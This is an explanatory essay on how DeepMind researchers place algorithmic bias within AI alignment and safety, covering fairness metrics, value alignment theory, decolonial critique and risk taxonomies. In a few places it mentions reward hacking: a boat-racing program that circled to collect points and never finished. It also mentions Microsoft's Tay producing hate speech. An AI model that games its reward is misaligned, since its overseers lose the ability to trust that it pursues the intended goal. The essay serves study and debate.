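# How Google DeepMind researchers place bias within AI alignment and safety

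## What bias, alignment and safety mean, and who the researchers are

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that an AI system's outputs or errors impose on a social group. For example, a parole tool may wrongly label harmless people as dangerous more often in one group than in another, or a chatbot may keep completing sentences about one religion with descriptions of violence. Some researchers see this as a failure of alignment, the task of making AI act in accordance with human values. Others see it as an injustice for which the institutions that built and used the system are at fault, even if it worked as designed, and both views could be true of the same case. Since 2020, a group of researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, has written about discrimination as part of alignment and safety, though much of the field had treated it as a separate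 subject.

### Bias and the harms it causes

Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean the gap between a model's prediction and the truth. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, separate the two senses. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a language model learns to predict the words of its training text. Reproducing that text more closely reduces the model's statistical error, but if the text is full of stereotypes, it also carries them into the output.

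Researchers use even the social sense of "bias" loosely. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that researchers used "racial bias" for different things, including software that scores tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets, and numerical representations of words in which African-American names sit closer to unpleasant terms. Blodgett and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour biased is already a moral judgement, so researchers should say whom it harms, how, and why that is wrong.

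The researchers divide the harms into two kinds, following a distinction that fairness scholars drew in 2017. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities between social groups. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, give the example of a widely used American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past health spending to select them for extra care, and rejected African-American patients at a higher rate than white ones. Representational harm is stereotyping, misrepresenting or demeaning a social group, and it can occur even when nobody loses a job or a loan. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases.

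Allocational harm is much harder to measure in language models than representational harm. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 papers named it as a motive, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a later DeepMind paper, therefore adds a substitute, "capability fairness", meaning that a model performs equally well for different groups, or differs only with good reason. This is easier to test, but the test measures a likely cause of harm rather than the harm itself.

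### Why "fair" has to be specified

An invented example shows how much the word "fair" leaves open. A parole board uses a tool that flags prisoners as likely to reoffend. Groups A and B each have 100 prisoners, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B go on to reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the prisoners who go on to reoffend, and 80% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
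| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| All people the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged wrongly | 20% | 5% |

The tool treats the two groups equally by both measures in the set-up. But among people who would have stayed out of trouble, it is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

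This is no quirk of the chosen numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relation:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. If the tool instead wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 non-reoffenders in B, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%. But it would then flag 32 people in B, of whom 16 reoffend, so a flag would mean an 80% chance of reoffending in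 A and a 50% chance in B.

The dispute behind the paper concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. With rates that far apart, a tool that meets Northpointe's standard will fail ProPublica's to some degree. The algebra does not determine which standard should take priority, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

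### Alignment, safety and the sociotechnical view

Choosing between those standards belongs to what Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the normative part of value alignment, which is about which values to encode in a system and who has the right to decide. The technical part is about how to encode values so that the system reliably does what it ought to do. Gabriel's example of a technical failure is a program that engineers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Everybody knew what that program was meant to do, whereas people may agree on every number in the table for the parole tool and still disagree about what the tool is for. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, use the term "social value misalignment" for systems that conflict with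 values a society holds, such as fairness.

"Safety" has a narrow sense and a wide one. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that writers often define the field as exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. A biased parole tool would hardly count as a safety problem under that definition. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) use the wide sense, in which evaluating safety means evaluating risks of harm to people or broader systems, including harm from stereotyping.

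Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving "safety" for human extinction implies that police discrimination is not a safety issue for the people who suffer it. They are equally wary of calling a biased decision about somebody's job or credit a "misalignment", which can sound like a euphemism. This second objection is directly relevant to the DeepMind researchers, who deliberately describe bias as misalignment.

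A "sociotechnical" approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Weidinger and colleagues observe that the technology needs both humans and machines to work as intended, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether it is safe. For example, a high risk score can contribute to a harsher sentence in some American states. The federal courts use a different instrument, meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, and a high score there may bring a person something closer to a benefit. A mistakenly high score therefore does different harm in the two settings, and examining the software alone would not show which setting it was used in.

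### Two research communities

One community of researchers works on fairness and on harm that AI systems already do. Its two main conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society, both date from 2018. Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace its ideas to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Its members tend to explain harmful outputs by the history and institutions behind them. They look for remedies in the model, in regulation and in involving affected people in design. Typical concerns include facial recognition and automated decisions that people have no way to appeal.

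The other community works on keeping advanced AI under human control. Roytburg and Miller begin its history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned such worries into a list of engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did. Another is how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing existential catastrophe as a moral priority, has strongly influenced this community. The community's members usually trace a failure to a badly specified objective.

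The two sides came to look like rivals partly because they compete for money and attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues recount that other researchers who also worked on the risks of AI attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already doing harm. Researchers on the control side complain that their critics dismiss the danger without sound arguments. Another objection, which comes from engineering and which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that a demand for "justice" may be too unspecific to build into a model. Much of this dispute rests on a factual disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Biased software can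 look like the lesser problem if uncontrollable AI is likely, but if the chance is negligible, the money spent on preventing it could have gone to people who are being harmed now.

Labels have made the division between researchers worse. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) warned that "near-term" and "long-term" each combine several separate questions, such as when a problem arises and how severe it is, and that people who identify with one label end up misunderstanding those who identify with the other. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to the field, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) starts from this remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*.

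In published papers, researchers in the two fields ignore each other's work more often than they attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers from both fields as disengaged, meaning that they mentioned the other field's positions at most in passing. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational. A language model classified the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of the classifications by hand, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead, and found that 83.1% of collaborations in their sample of 6,442 conference papers were within one field. However, they assigned people to fields by counting keywords, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

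The fields do meet in work on value alignment. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found to engage seriously with the other field, whether to attack it or build on it, roughly a third dealt with moral reasoning and a similar share with reward modelling, which trains a system on a learned measure of what people want. Among disengaged papers, about a tenth dealt with each topic. Kasirzadeh co-wrote the 2021 DeepMind report on language models and lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations.

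### The researchers and their main works

Iason Gabriel is a political philosopher. According to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, he has worked at the company since 2017 and was for a time the only philosopher at any leading AI laboratory. The programme of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* for 2026–27 lists him as Senior Staff Research Scientist and head of Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team.

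Laura Weidinger was a DeepMind researcher when she led the 2021 and 2023 reports. The Gradient Podcast introduced her as a senior research scientist at DeepMind who was also writing a Cambridge doctorate in the philosophy of science on how to measure the ethics of AI systems. She now describes herself on her website as a "Responsible AI Researcher & Speaker". She has also contributed to DeepMind's language models, including Gopher, Sparrow and Gemini.

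Shakir Mohamed, a machine-learning researcher, and William Isaac were at DeepMind when they wrote *Decolonial AI* with Marie-Therese Png, who was at the University of Oxford. Isaac had earlier studied predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will occur. He and Gabriel co-wrote both reports that Weidinger led, but Mohamed and Png did not. The 2021 report had 23 authors from both sides of the divide, including Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed supervising advanced AI by having two systems debate each other before a human judge, and Abeba Birhane, a critic of the datasets on which companies train large models.

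In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The earlier works therefore carry the old name and the last one the new. The four main works are:

- 2020 (accepted in May): *Decolonial AI*, by Mohamed and colleagues
- October 2020: *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by Gabriel
- December 2021: *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger and colleagues
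- October 2023: *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger and colleagues

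## The arguments that bias is a failure of alignment or an effect of power

### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Some researchers hope that engineers can first learn how to load values into AI systems and choose the values later. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximise happiness. It is much less clear how to train such a program to respect rights, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would produce more benefit overall. The technique engineers choose may therefore limit which values they can load.

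Letting a system learn values from people's behaviour does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide whose behaviour to use, and those people may be wrong. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the Moral Machine experiment, which gathered millions of people's intuitions about moral trade-offs that self-driving cars might face. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. This view is common but hard to justify, and a car that learned its values from those answers could learn it.

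Gabriel then considers six things that a system could align with. An invented example shows how each bears on bias. A manager who has usually passed over women asks an AI system to shortlist job applicants.

A system that aligns with the manager's instructions follows them literally, which is the mistake in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Aligning with expressed intentions means working out what the manager meant, but the manager may mean something harmful. A system that aligns with revealed preferences infers what the manager wants from past choices, so it learns to pass over women. Informed preferences are the ones the manager would have with full information and sound reasoning. That would correct a false belief that women do the job worse, but a well-informed manager can still prefer men. Aligning with the manager's interests means doing what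 is objectively good for the manager, which can still wrong somebody else. Finally, a system that aligns with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, because principles can leave people free to direct a system within limits. John Stuart Mill's rule, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they harm others. But people disagree about morality, often reasonably. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel argues that even somebody who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason. Building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. The task is therefore to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

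Gabriel explores three ways of finding them. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate. Rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance on what a system should do. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics are a weaker basis for consensus than they look. Jobin and colleagues' 2019 review of 84 documents, which Gabriel cites, found that they shared words such as "fairness" but differed on what those words required. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were poorly represented.

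Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. DeepMind researchers later turned it into experiments with real participants, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe, and suggests more tentatively that they might require it to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Applied globally, that rule would mean AI had to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as value-aligned.

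The remaining option is social choice, which combines individual views by a formula or a vote. Theorems by Condorcet, Kenneth Arrow and others show that every consistent formula for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Voting and public discussion still have some of these problems, but they can give a decision legitimacy. Gabriel thinks the three approaches can be combined.

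### From unfair systems to "social value misalignment"

Gabriel's paper discusses bias in only a few places. In discussing revealed preferences, Gabriel notes that people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less, so a system trained on their choices may act on data that reflects "entrenched discrimination". For example, a woman whom employers have repeatedly rejected may stop applying for senior posts, and a system that learns from her applications will then offer her junior ones while faithfully serving her preferences. Elsewhere, Gabriel treats the criticism of American parole tools as an early attempt to hold AI to a society's own principles of justice. Gabriel also observes that people who agree on "fairness" may disagree about whether it covers only the process, such as the absence of harmful bias, or also who gains and who loses from the technology.

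A year later, Gabriel and Ghazavi go further and say that bias is misalignment. They draw on Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses, the New York planner whose low bridges limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to richer public spaces. They argue that technologies can lock in values and that algorithmic bias is the same problem in machine learning. Their examples are systems that associated jobs with gender stereotypes, recommended parole or police patrols on the basis of historically compromised data, or analysed the faces of women and non-white people less accurately. They call this social value misalignment, because the systems are all out of line with values such as fairness, "or with what we as a society want them to do".

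The "or" joins two standards, and a technology can meet one while failing the other. On Winner's account, Moses's bridges did what their designer wanted, and a society that accepted segregation might have wanted it too. The bridges would then count as aligned if misalignment means conflict with the values a society holds, but not if it means conflict with fairness, though that standard requires somebody to say what is fair. Gabriel and Ghazavi ask in a footnote what to say about technology when a whole society is in error. Gabriel partly answers this in an earlier paper, where he says that a society's own principles are only a starting point and that designers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices that have wide local support.

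Gabriel and Keeling (2024) repeat the claim in stronger terms in *Value Alignment*, a chapter of DeepMind's report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They describe biased systems in criminal justice, policing, health care, welfare, lending and employment as real-world examples of value misalignment. These systems "performed – or were used –" in ways that fell short of principles such as equal treatment before the law. Because this description includes how systems were used, an institution's conduct can make a system misaligned even if the software itself is unchanged.

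Most technical work is about whether a system serves one person or one group, but Gabriel and Keeling consider four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. In their account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer at the expense of the user. It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society and benefits nobody, and they give an unfair technology as an example.

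Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, shift the emphasis from what a society values to what its members can justify to one another. They reject two common targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. They argue that AI should instead be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process. On this view, bias is still a failure of alignment, but the objection to it is stronger. A majority's prejudice may be one of a society's values, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it to the people it disadvantages.

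### Coloniality and algorithmic harm

Mohamed and colleagues begin with history rather than principles. Colonial powers seized territory, exploited land and labour, and controlled social institutions. Coloniality is what remains after colonial rule ends, including hierarchies of race and gender and assumptions about whose knowledge counts. Mohamed and colleagues also borrow a distinction between the metropole, where power is concentrated, and the periphery, which has less power and contests the metropole's authority. They suggest that technology companies are now metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery.

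They sort the resulting harms into three categories. Algorithmic oppression is the unjust subordination of one group to another through automated systems, as when airport scanners systematically flag trans people's bodies for security checks. Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the institutions and industries around a system take unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. For example, the British firm Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there than at home. Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets or rights in a few hands through policy. Their example is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not see their interests represented in it.

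Oppression, in this sense, overlaps heavily with algorithmic bias. The other two categories are broader because they concern how and where companies develop AI and who writes the rules. A fairness test of Cambridge Analytica's outputs could have missed what was wrong with trying them out on Kenyan voters. A model could treat all its users equally well and still depend on poorly paid workers in former colonies who labelled its training data.

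Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics in response. The first, "critical technical practice", comes from the AI researcher Philip Agre, who wanted developers to question their hidden assumptions while they build. The second is "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from those at the periphery. For example, users exposed the limits of a tool that scores text for toxicity, and its makers documented improvements in later versions. The third is to build political communities that can contest and reverse AI systems. Groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, serve as models.

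Mohamed and colleagues want researchers to discuss technical safety and social safety together. They describe the "specification problem", a mismatch between what people want a system to do and what it does, and then ask whose wants these are and who has the power to state them. They fault the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from 2017, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence without distinguishing technical safety from social safety. They cite Gabriel in this passage, and Gabriel cites them to support the concern that some people are already imposing their values on others through AI.

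The two arguments disagree about where the fault lies, as the American healthcare algorithm that relied on past spending shows. On Gabriel's account, spending is a bad proxy for what people value, and designers should replace it with a better one. Mohamed and colleagues point out that large health systems had stressed cost and value for money when they chose such tools, at the expense of other values such as reducing inequity. A better proxy would fix this algorithm, but the same buyers would still choose the next one by the same criteria. In New Orleans, the data firm Palantir and the city's police tried out predictive software without public approval, and it disproportionately affected African-Americans. This case is harder for Gabriel's account because more accurate predictions would not have given residents a say in whether the software was used.

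Gabriel has since moved closer to this view, arguing in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that some uses of AI fall under egalitarian norms of justice, which require "substantively fair outcomes" and particular attention to the worst-off. This settles the question about process and outcome that the 2020 paper left open. But Mohamed and colleagues are at least as concerned with who gets to write such principles.

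Mohamed and colleagues' historical claim is harder to assess than their moral one. They hold that discussions of power and inequality in AI are incomplete if they ignore colonial continuities, but their cases illustrate this claim without testing it. Companies may send data labelling to former colonies because wages are low and labour law is weak, and they would presumably do the same in a poor country that had never been a colony. Mohamed and colleagues can answer that colonial rule helped to produce the low wages, and they cite economic research linking colonial activity to present inequality. That answer is more convincing for labour markets than for a recruitment tool that discriminates against women, where colonial history seems to add little to the explanation. They acknowledge that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can oversimplify people's lives, and that scholars who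 use the theory risk "speaking for the oppressed". They propose drawing on other critical traditions as well.

### Does "misalignment" hide who wrongs whom?

Kalluri (2020) raised one objection to the language of alignment in the title of a *Nature* article, "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". A system is misaligned when it fails to meet a standard, whereas discrimination is something that people and institutions do to other people. Calling a parole tool misaligned leaves out the board that relied on it and the prisoner who stayed in prison because of it. It can also suggest that the remedy is to adjust the tool.

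Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, similarly argue that alignment in general presents the political question of who may decide how AI should behave as a technical problem about shared values. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. The company hired 40 contractors to write and rank sample answers, after screening them for how readily they detected sensitive content. Among other things, the contractors judged whether an answer denigrated a legally protected group. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict such judgements and used it to steer InstructGPT. The contractors OpenAI had selected thus helped determine what counted as demeaning for everyone who used the system.

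Schwerzmann and Campolo also quote Gabriel's statement that value alignment aims to align AI with human values, and they call it tautological. This is unfair to the 2020 paper, because Gabriel goes on to ask who has the right to choose the values and concludes that the problem is political. The criticism of industry practice is stronger, and Gabriel and Keeling largely concede it, writing that the principles developers use are often not transparent and rest partly on private decisions.

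Gabriel and Keeling's four-party scheme is the best reply to the objection, because it requires anyone who calls a system misaligned to say who gains and who loses. If a developer skips fairness testing to release a product sooner, the developer is the party that gains under this scheme. However, the scheme treats society as a single party. When a hiring tool ranks men above equally qualified women, the men who get the jobs gain at the women's expense, and both groups belong to society. Gabriel and Keeling recognise that society "is not a monolith", but none of their eight kinds of misalignment covers one social group gaining at another's expense. They also suggest that some failures of fairness benefit no one. That may be true when a bank turns away reliable borrowers, but Mohamed and colleagues would expect such cases to be the exception.

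Fair principles would not remove the problem of power either, because somebody has to apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label training data to judges. Even when labellers are told to follow rules such as "don't be racist", they must decide what each rule means and which one prevails in a conflict. The paper warns that too much unexamined discretion leads to "alignment-washing", a false appearance of ethical compliance. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of these decisions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, conclude that none of three leading methods (crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution) gives morally controversial outputs political legitimacy.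 These findings count against current methods more than against Gabriel's theory, which gives critics a reason to call the methods inadequate. But they show that practice is far from the fair process the theory relies on.

### Is the definition too wide?

An opposite worry is that this use of "alignment" covers too much. Gabriel describes maximally aligned AI as AI that does what it ought to do. Gabriel and Keeling count a system as misaligned if it has "destructive social consequences", even if nobody benefits. On such definitions, "misaligned" comes close to meaning "bad". The term then applies both to the boat-racing program, which an engineer can fix, and to a parole tool that its buyers use as intended, which a legislature may have to deal with. Some company safety documents adopt a narrower definition that is easier to test, under which a system is misaligned only if it pursued ends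 that its developer or user did not intend.

The wide definition doesn't count every problem as misalignment. Gabriel and Keeling say that an assistant whose strong privacy protections cost its developer money may be commercially unviable without being misaligned. More importantly, "alignment" becomes precise once a speaker says what the system is or isn't aligned with. The system that learned from the biased manager is aligned with the manager's revealed preferences but misaligned with a principle of equal treatment. Both facts matter because a system that learned those preferences more accurately would discriminate more consistently. Someone who used only the narrow definition would call that progress in alignment and would need other terms to describe what had gone wrong.

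Calling bias a failure of alignment does not settle what counts as bias. For Gabriel and Keeling, whether a system favours one party "disproportionately" depends on principles that a fair process has yet to produce. Until it does, two people can agree that an unfair parole tool is misaligned and still disagree, as ProPublica and Northpointe did, about which error rates make it unfair. The argument that bias is an effect of power gives good reasons for prisoners and their families to have a say in choosing between those standards, but it does not establish which one they should choose.

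## Where risk taxonomies and company safety documents put bias

DeepMind researchers drew up two lists of AI risks, in 2021 and 2023, and in both they put unfair treatment of social groups in the first category. The company's framework for severe risks does not mention bias.

### The 2021 list of language-model risks

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues group 21 risks into six areas. The first area is "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity". The others are information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and a mixed group covering automation, access and the environment.

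The first area contains four risks:

- Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination. In stories that GPT-3 wrote, characters with female names appeared more often in plots about family and appearance, and the text described them as less powerful than male characters.
- Exclusionary norms, which are assumptions that leave some people out of a category. A model might define a family as a married man and woman with children.
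- Toxic language, such as insults, threats and incitement. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after it produced hate speech and denied the Holocaust.
- Lower performance for some languages and social groups. Speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft worked less well for speakers of African American English than for speakers of white American English.

Some stereotypes are visible only across many outputs. If a model always makes the villain male in its fantasy stories, someone who reads only one story won't notice. Weidinger and colleagues call such bias "distributional" and point out that finding it requires different tests from those that inspect one answer at a time.

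The researchers label each risk "observed" or "anticipated". An observed risk is well documented and needs a strategy to reduce it, whereas an anticipated one needs more research to establish how likely it is. All four risks in the first area are observed, while the four malicious uses, which include cheaper disinformation and help with writing malware, are all anticipated. The labels reflect the evidence in the summer of 2021, when the researchers finished the report, not how severe each risk is. By 2023, Weidinger and colleagues could cite real cases of scammers imitating a trusted person's voice.

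The 2021 report also covers discrimination outside its first area. Its discussion of human-computer interaction includes assistants that present themselves as women. A study of five voice assistants in South Korea found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Product designers make choices like these, so cleaning the training data would not remove the problem. The report's discussion of access covers people who lack the hardware, internet connection or skills to benefit from language models. Developers also find it easier to build products for groups that a model already serves well, which leaves other groups with fewer good products.

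Safety measures can themselves discriminate. Toxicity detectors tend to penalise African American English, so a developer who uses one to remove toxic language from a model's output may silence the people the detector was supposed to protect.

### Success at the wrong task

Weidinger and colleagues explain most of this bias by what language models learn to do, which is to predict text. Suppose that 80% of the training sentences beginning "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and 20% with "he". In training, the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives "she" the probability q, its average penalty is

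−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.8, the share in the text, so a model that predicts perfectly reproduces the stereotype exactly. If the software always picks the most probable next word, it will write "she" every time, making the output even more stereotyped than the text. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that this selection rule is one reason models entrench majority norms.

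Weidinger and colleagues' summary table attributes all four risks in the first area to models "accurately reflecting natural speech". That fits stereotypes, norms and toxicity, but not lower performance. In one of their invented examples, a model can explain in English whether dolphins are fish but has no answer when asked in Czech. Such a model has learned Czech text badly, which they attribute in their longer discussion to a shortage of training data. More Czech data would make the model both more accurate and fairer, but a model that got better at predicting stereotyped text would still reproduce the stereotypes.

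Whether a model that learned its task too well is misaligned depends on which task is meant. Amazon once trained a tool on its own hiring history to rank job applicants by their CVs. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Amazon corrected for such terms, but the tool still favoured men because the company's past hiring had. Amazon had too little data on successful female applicants to retrain the tool, and abandoned the project.

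The tool did well at its assigned task of finding people like those Amazon had hired before. But Amazon presumably wanted the best applicants, and the tool failed at finding them. The boat-racing program failed in the same way, so bias here looks like misalignment even in the engineer's sense. But a prejudiced employer who bought the same tool would be like the manager who passed over women, and only an outside standard such as equal treatment would make the tool misaligned.

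Some definitions count only the pursuit of unintended goals as misalignment, which can be called "narrow misalignment." These definitions exclude the prejudiced employer's tool and may also exclude Amazon's, since it is doubtful whether software that matches CVs to past patterns pursues any goal of its own.

Weidinger and colleagues write that a model is "not safe for deployment and use" if developers have not done enough to reduce its harmful language. This conclusion does not depend on the definition, and it means that discrimination alone can make a model unsafe. They do not say how much reduction is enough, and they list when a model is "fair enough" as a question for future research.

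The report also excludes risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, so it does not rank bias against human extinction. A reader who thinks extinction matters far more can still accept its list of 21 risks. The report leaves out harm done while companies train models, including poor conditions for the workers who label data, which Mohamed and colleagues had treated as central.

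### Testing the model, its users and society

The 2023 report *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* covers how to test for such risks. Weidinger and colleagues borrow its main idea from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each component of a process for ways it could fail, and treated these checks together as proof that the whole was safe. This works poorly when people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause harm even if no single part fails. Engineers responded by studying whole systems, and Weidinger and colleagues want AI researchers to do the same.

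They propose testing at three layers. Capability tests cover the model and its parts, such as its training data, outputs and filters. Human interaction tests cover what happens when people use the system, including whether it works equally well for different users. Systemic impact tests cover effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. Researchers can work on all three at once, and none has priority over the others.

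A hypothetical example shows what each layer adds. An employer buys an assistant that scores CVs, and recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants. Men and women apply in equal numbers and are equally qualified.

At the capability layer, testers submit pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The scores for each sex follow a bell curve, and the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A developer might accept a gap this small.

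How much harm the gap does depends on how recruiters use the scores, which the human-interaction layer covers. If they interview the top half of applicants, 54% of interviewees will be men. If they interview only the top 5%, about 60% will be men, because a small shift in a bell curve changes the proportions most at its far end. Some recruiters might read the CVs themselves and correct the scores, while others might trust the scores completely.

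At the systemic layer, the effect of bias depends on how many employers use the same assistant. Suppose any one employer has a 50% chance of rejecting a particular well-qualified woman. If ten employers judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten rely on one assistant that gives her the same score each time, the chance is 50%. Weidinger and colleagues mention "algorithmic monocultures" as a source of sameness in knowledge and creative work, and the same reasoning applies to hiring. They also describe feedback between the layers. In this example, data about the employers' new hires could be used to train the assistant's next version, which would reintroduce the bias into the model.

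Weidinger and colleagues make the developer of a model mainly responsible for testing its capabilities, and the company that builds a product on it mainly responsible for testing how people use it. They think governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study the effects on society. This division of labour makes sense, but in the CV case each party might see only part of the problem. Most existing tests also stop at the capability layer.

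No test is neutral either, because people choose what it looks for and what result is acceptable. The paired CVs would reveal bias by sex but not by age, disability or social class, and somebody must decide whether a gap of 0.2 is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues want such thresholds to come from expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. This resembles Gabriel's demand for a fair process, applied to a single number. Weidinger and colleagues add that testing is pointless unless the results reach decision-makers in time to influence them, and that companies must be able to delay or stop a release.

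### How the 2023 report sorts harms

The 2023 report also has six areas of harm. The first is now "Representation and Toxicity", which covers unfair representation, worse performance for some groups, and toxic content. The report lists unequal access under socioeconomic and environmental harms, along with the exploitation of data workers, which the 2021 report had left out. The 2023 report no longer has a separate entry for gendered assistants.

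The 2023 list has no clear place for unfair decisions about jobs or loans, whereas the 2021 report named discrimination in its first heading and discussed recruitment under it. The CV assistant fits best under worse performance in the 2023 list, since it is less accurate for women than for men. That category is reasonable for a tool that makes mistakes, but awkward for one that an employer uses to exclude women deliberately.

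In a closing section on a shared framework for AI safety, Weidinger and colleagues argue that the split between research on present harms and research on extreme risks is becoming untenable, because both kinds of risk now come from the same models on increasingly similar timescales. They expect familiar risks to persist and change form as systems become more capable, as bias did when researchers moved from older language software to generative AI. Their three layers can be used to study stereotypes as well as help with cyberattacks.

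This is a good argument for counting bias as a safety problem, even if one doesn't call it misalignment. The framework covers harm to people, whatever the developer or user intended. A CV assistant that faithfully served a prejudiced employer would fail by that standard, although it would pass a test for narrow misalignment. But a laboratory could adopt all three layers of the framework and still spend nearly all its money and attention on tests for catastrophic capabilities.

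### The company's documents on severe risk

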